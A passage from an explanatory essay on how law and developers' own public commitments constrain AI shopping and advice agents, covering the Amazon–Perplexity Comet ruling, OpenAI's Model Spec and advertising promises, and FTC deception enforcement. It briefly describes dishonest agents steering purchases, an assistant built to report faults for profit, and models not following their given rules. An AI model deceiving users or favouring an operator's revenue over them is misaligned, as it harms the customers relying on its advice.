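Shops that block agents are in a different position from filter providers because they are protecting their own websites. Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet shopping agent under a law against unauthorized access to computers. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the preliminary order against Comet. According to Legal 500, the court held, on the evidence it had, that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems.

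The ruling is good for customers who want an agent to shop for them on a site that would prefer to show them adverts. But the maker of a dishonest agent may use the same reasoning to argue that the customer made the purchase. That argument may fail, because the ruling concerned access to computers, not responsibility for bad advice.

### Promises that developers make themselves

Developers can change their assistants faster than any legislature can act, and several have made public commitments. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the change, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and includes honesty and transparency among the other values. Faithfulness to intent is difficult to apply when the operator wants to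 make a sale and the user wants to save money.

More specific promises are easier to check, such as OpenAI's promise that adverts won't influence ChatGPT's answers. Microsoft's principle that an agent must never have more rights than its user is even easier to check, because a technician can do it on a single computer. Finke and Casper have already come close to testing Anthropic's instruction that Claude shouldn't favour the company.

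A company can change the rules it writes for itself, as OpenAI did with its rules on adverts about health and finance. Models also don't always follow the rules they are given, as GPT-5.1's flight recommendations showed.

A public promise still has some legal force, because a company that breaks it has deceived its customers, as the FTC alleged Avast did. Regulators therefore have a reason to welcome precise promises, which cautious company lawyers have a reason to avoid.

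The promises also cover too few companies. OpenAI's commitment about adverts applies to ChatGPT, but a repair business can build an assistant on OpenAI's model and earn money from every fault the assistant reports. OpenAI can prohibit deception in its terms of service, as Paddle could have refused to process payments for Restoro, but to enforce those terms it would have to look for dishonest operators among its own paying customers.
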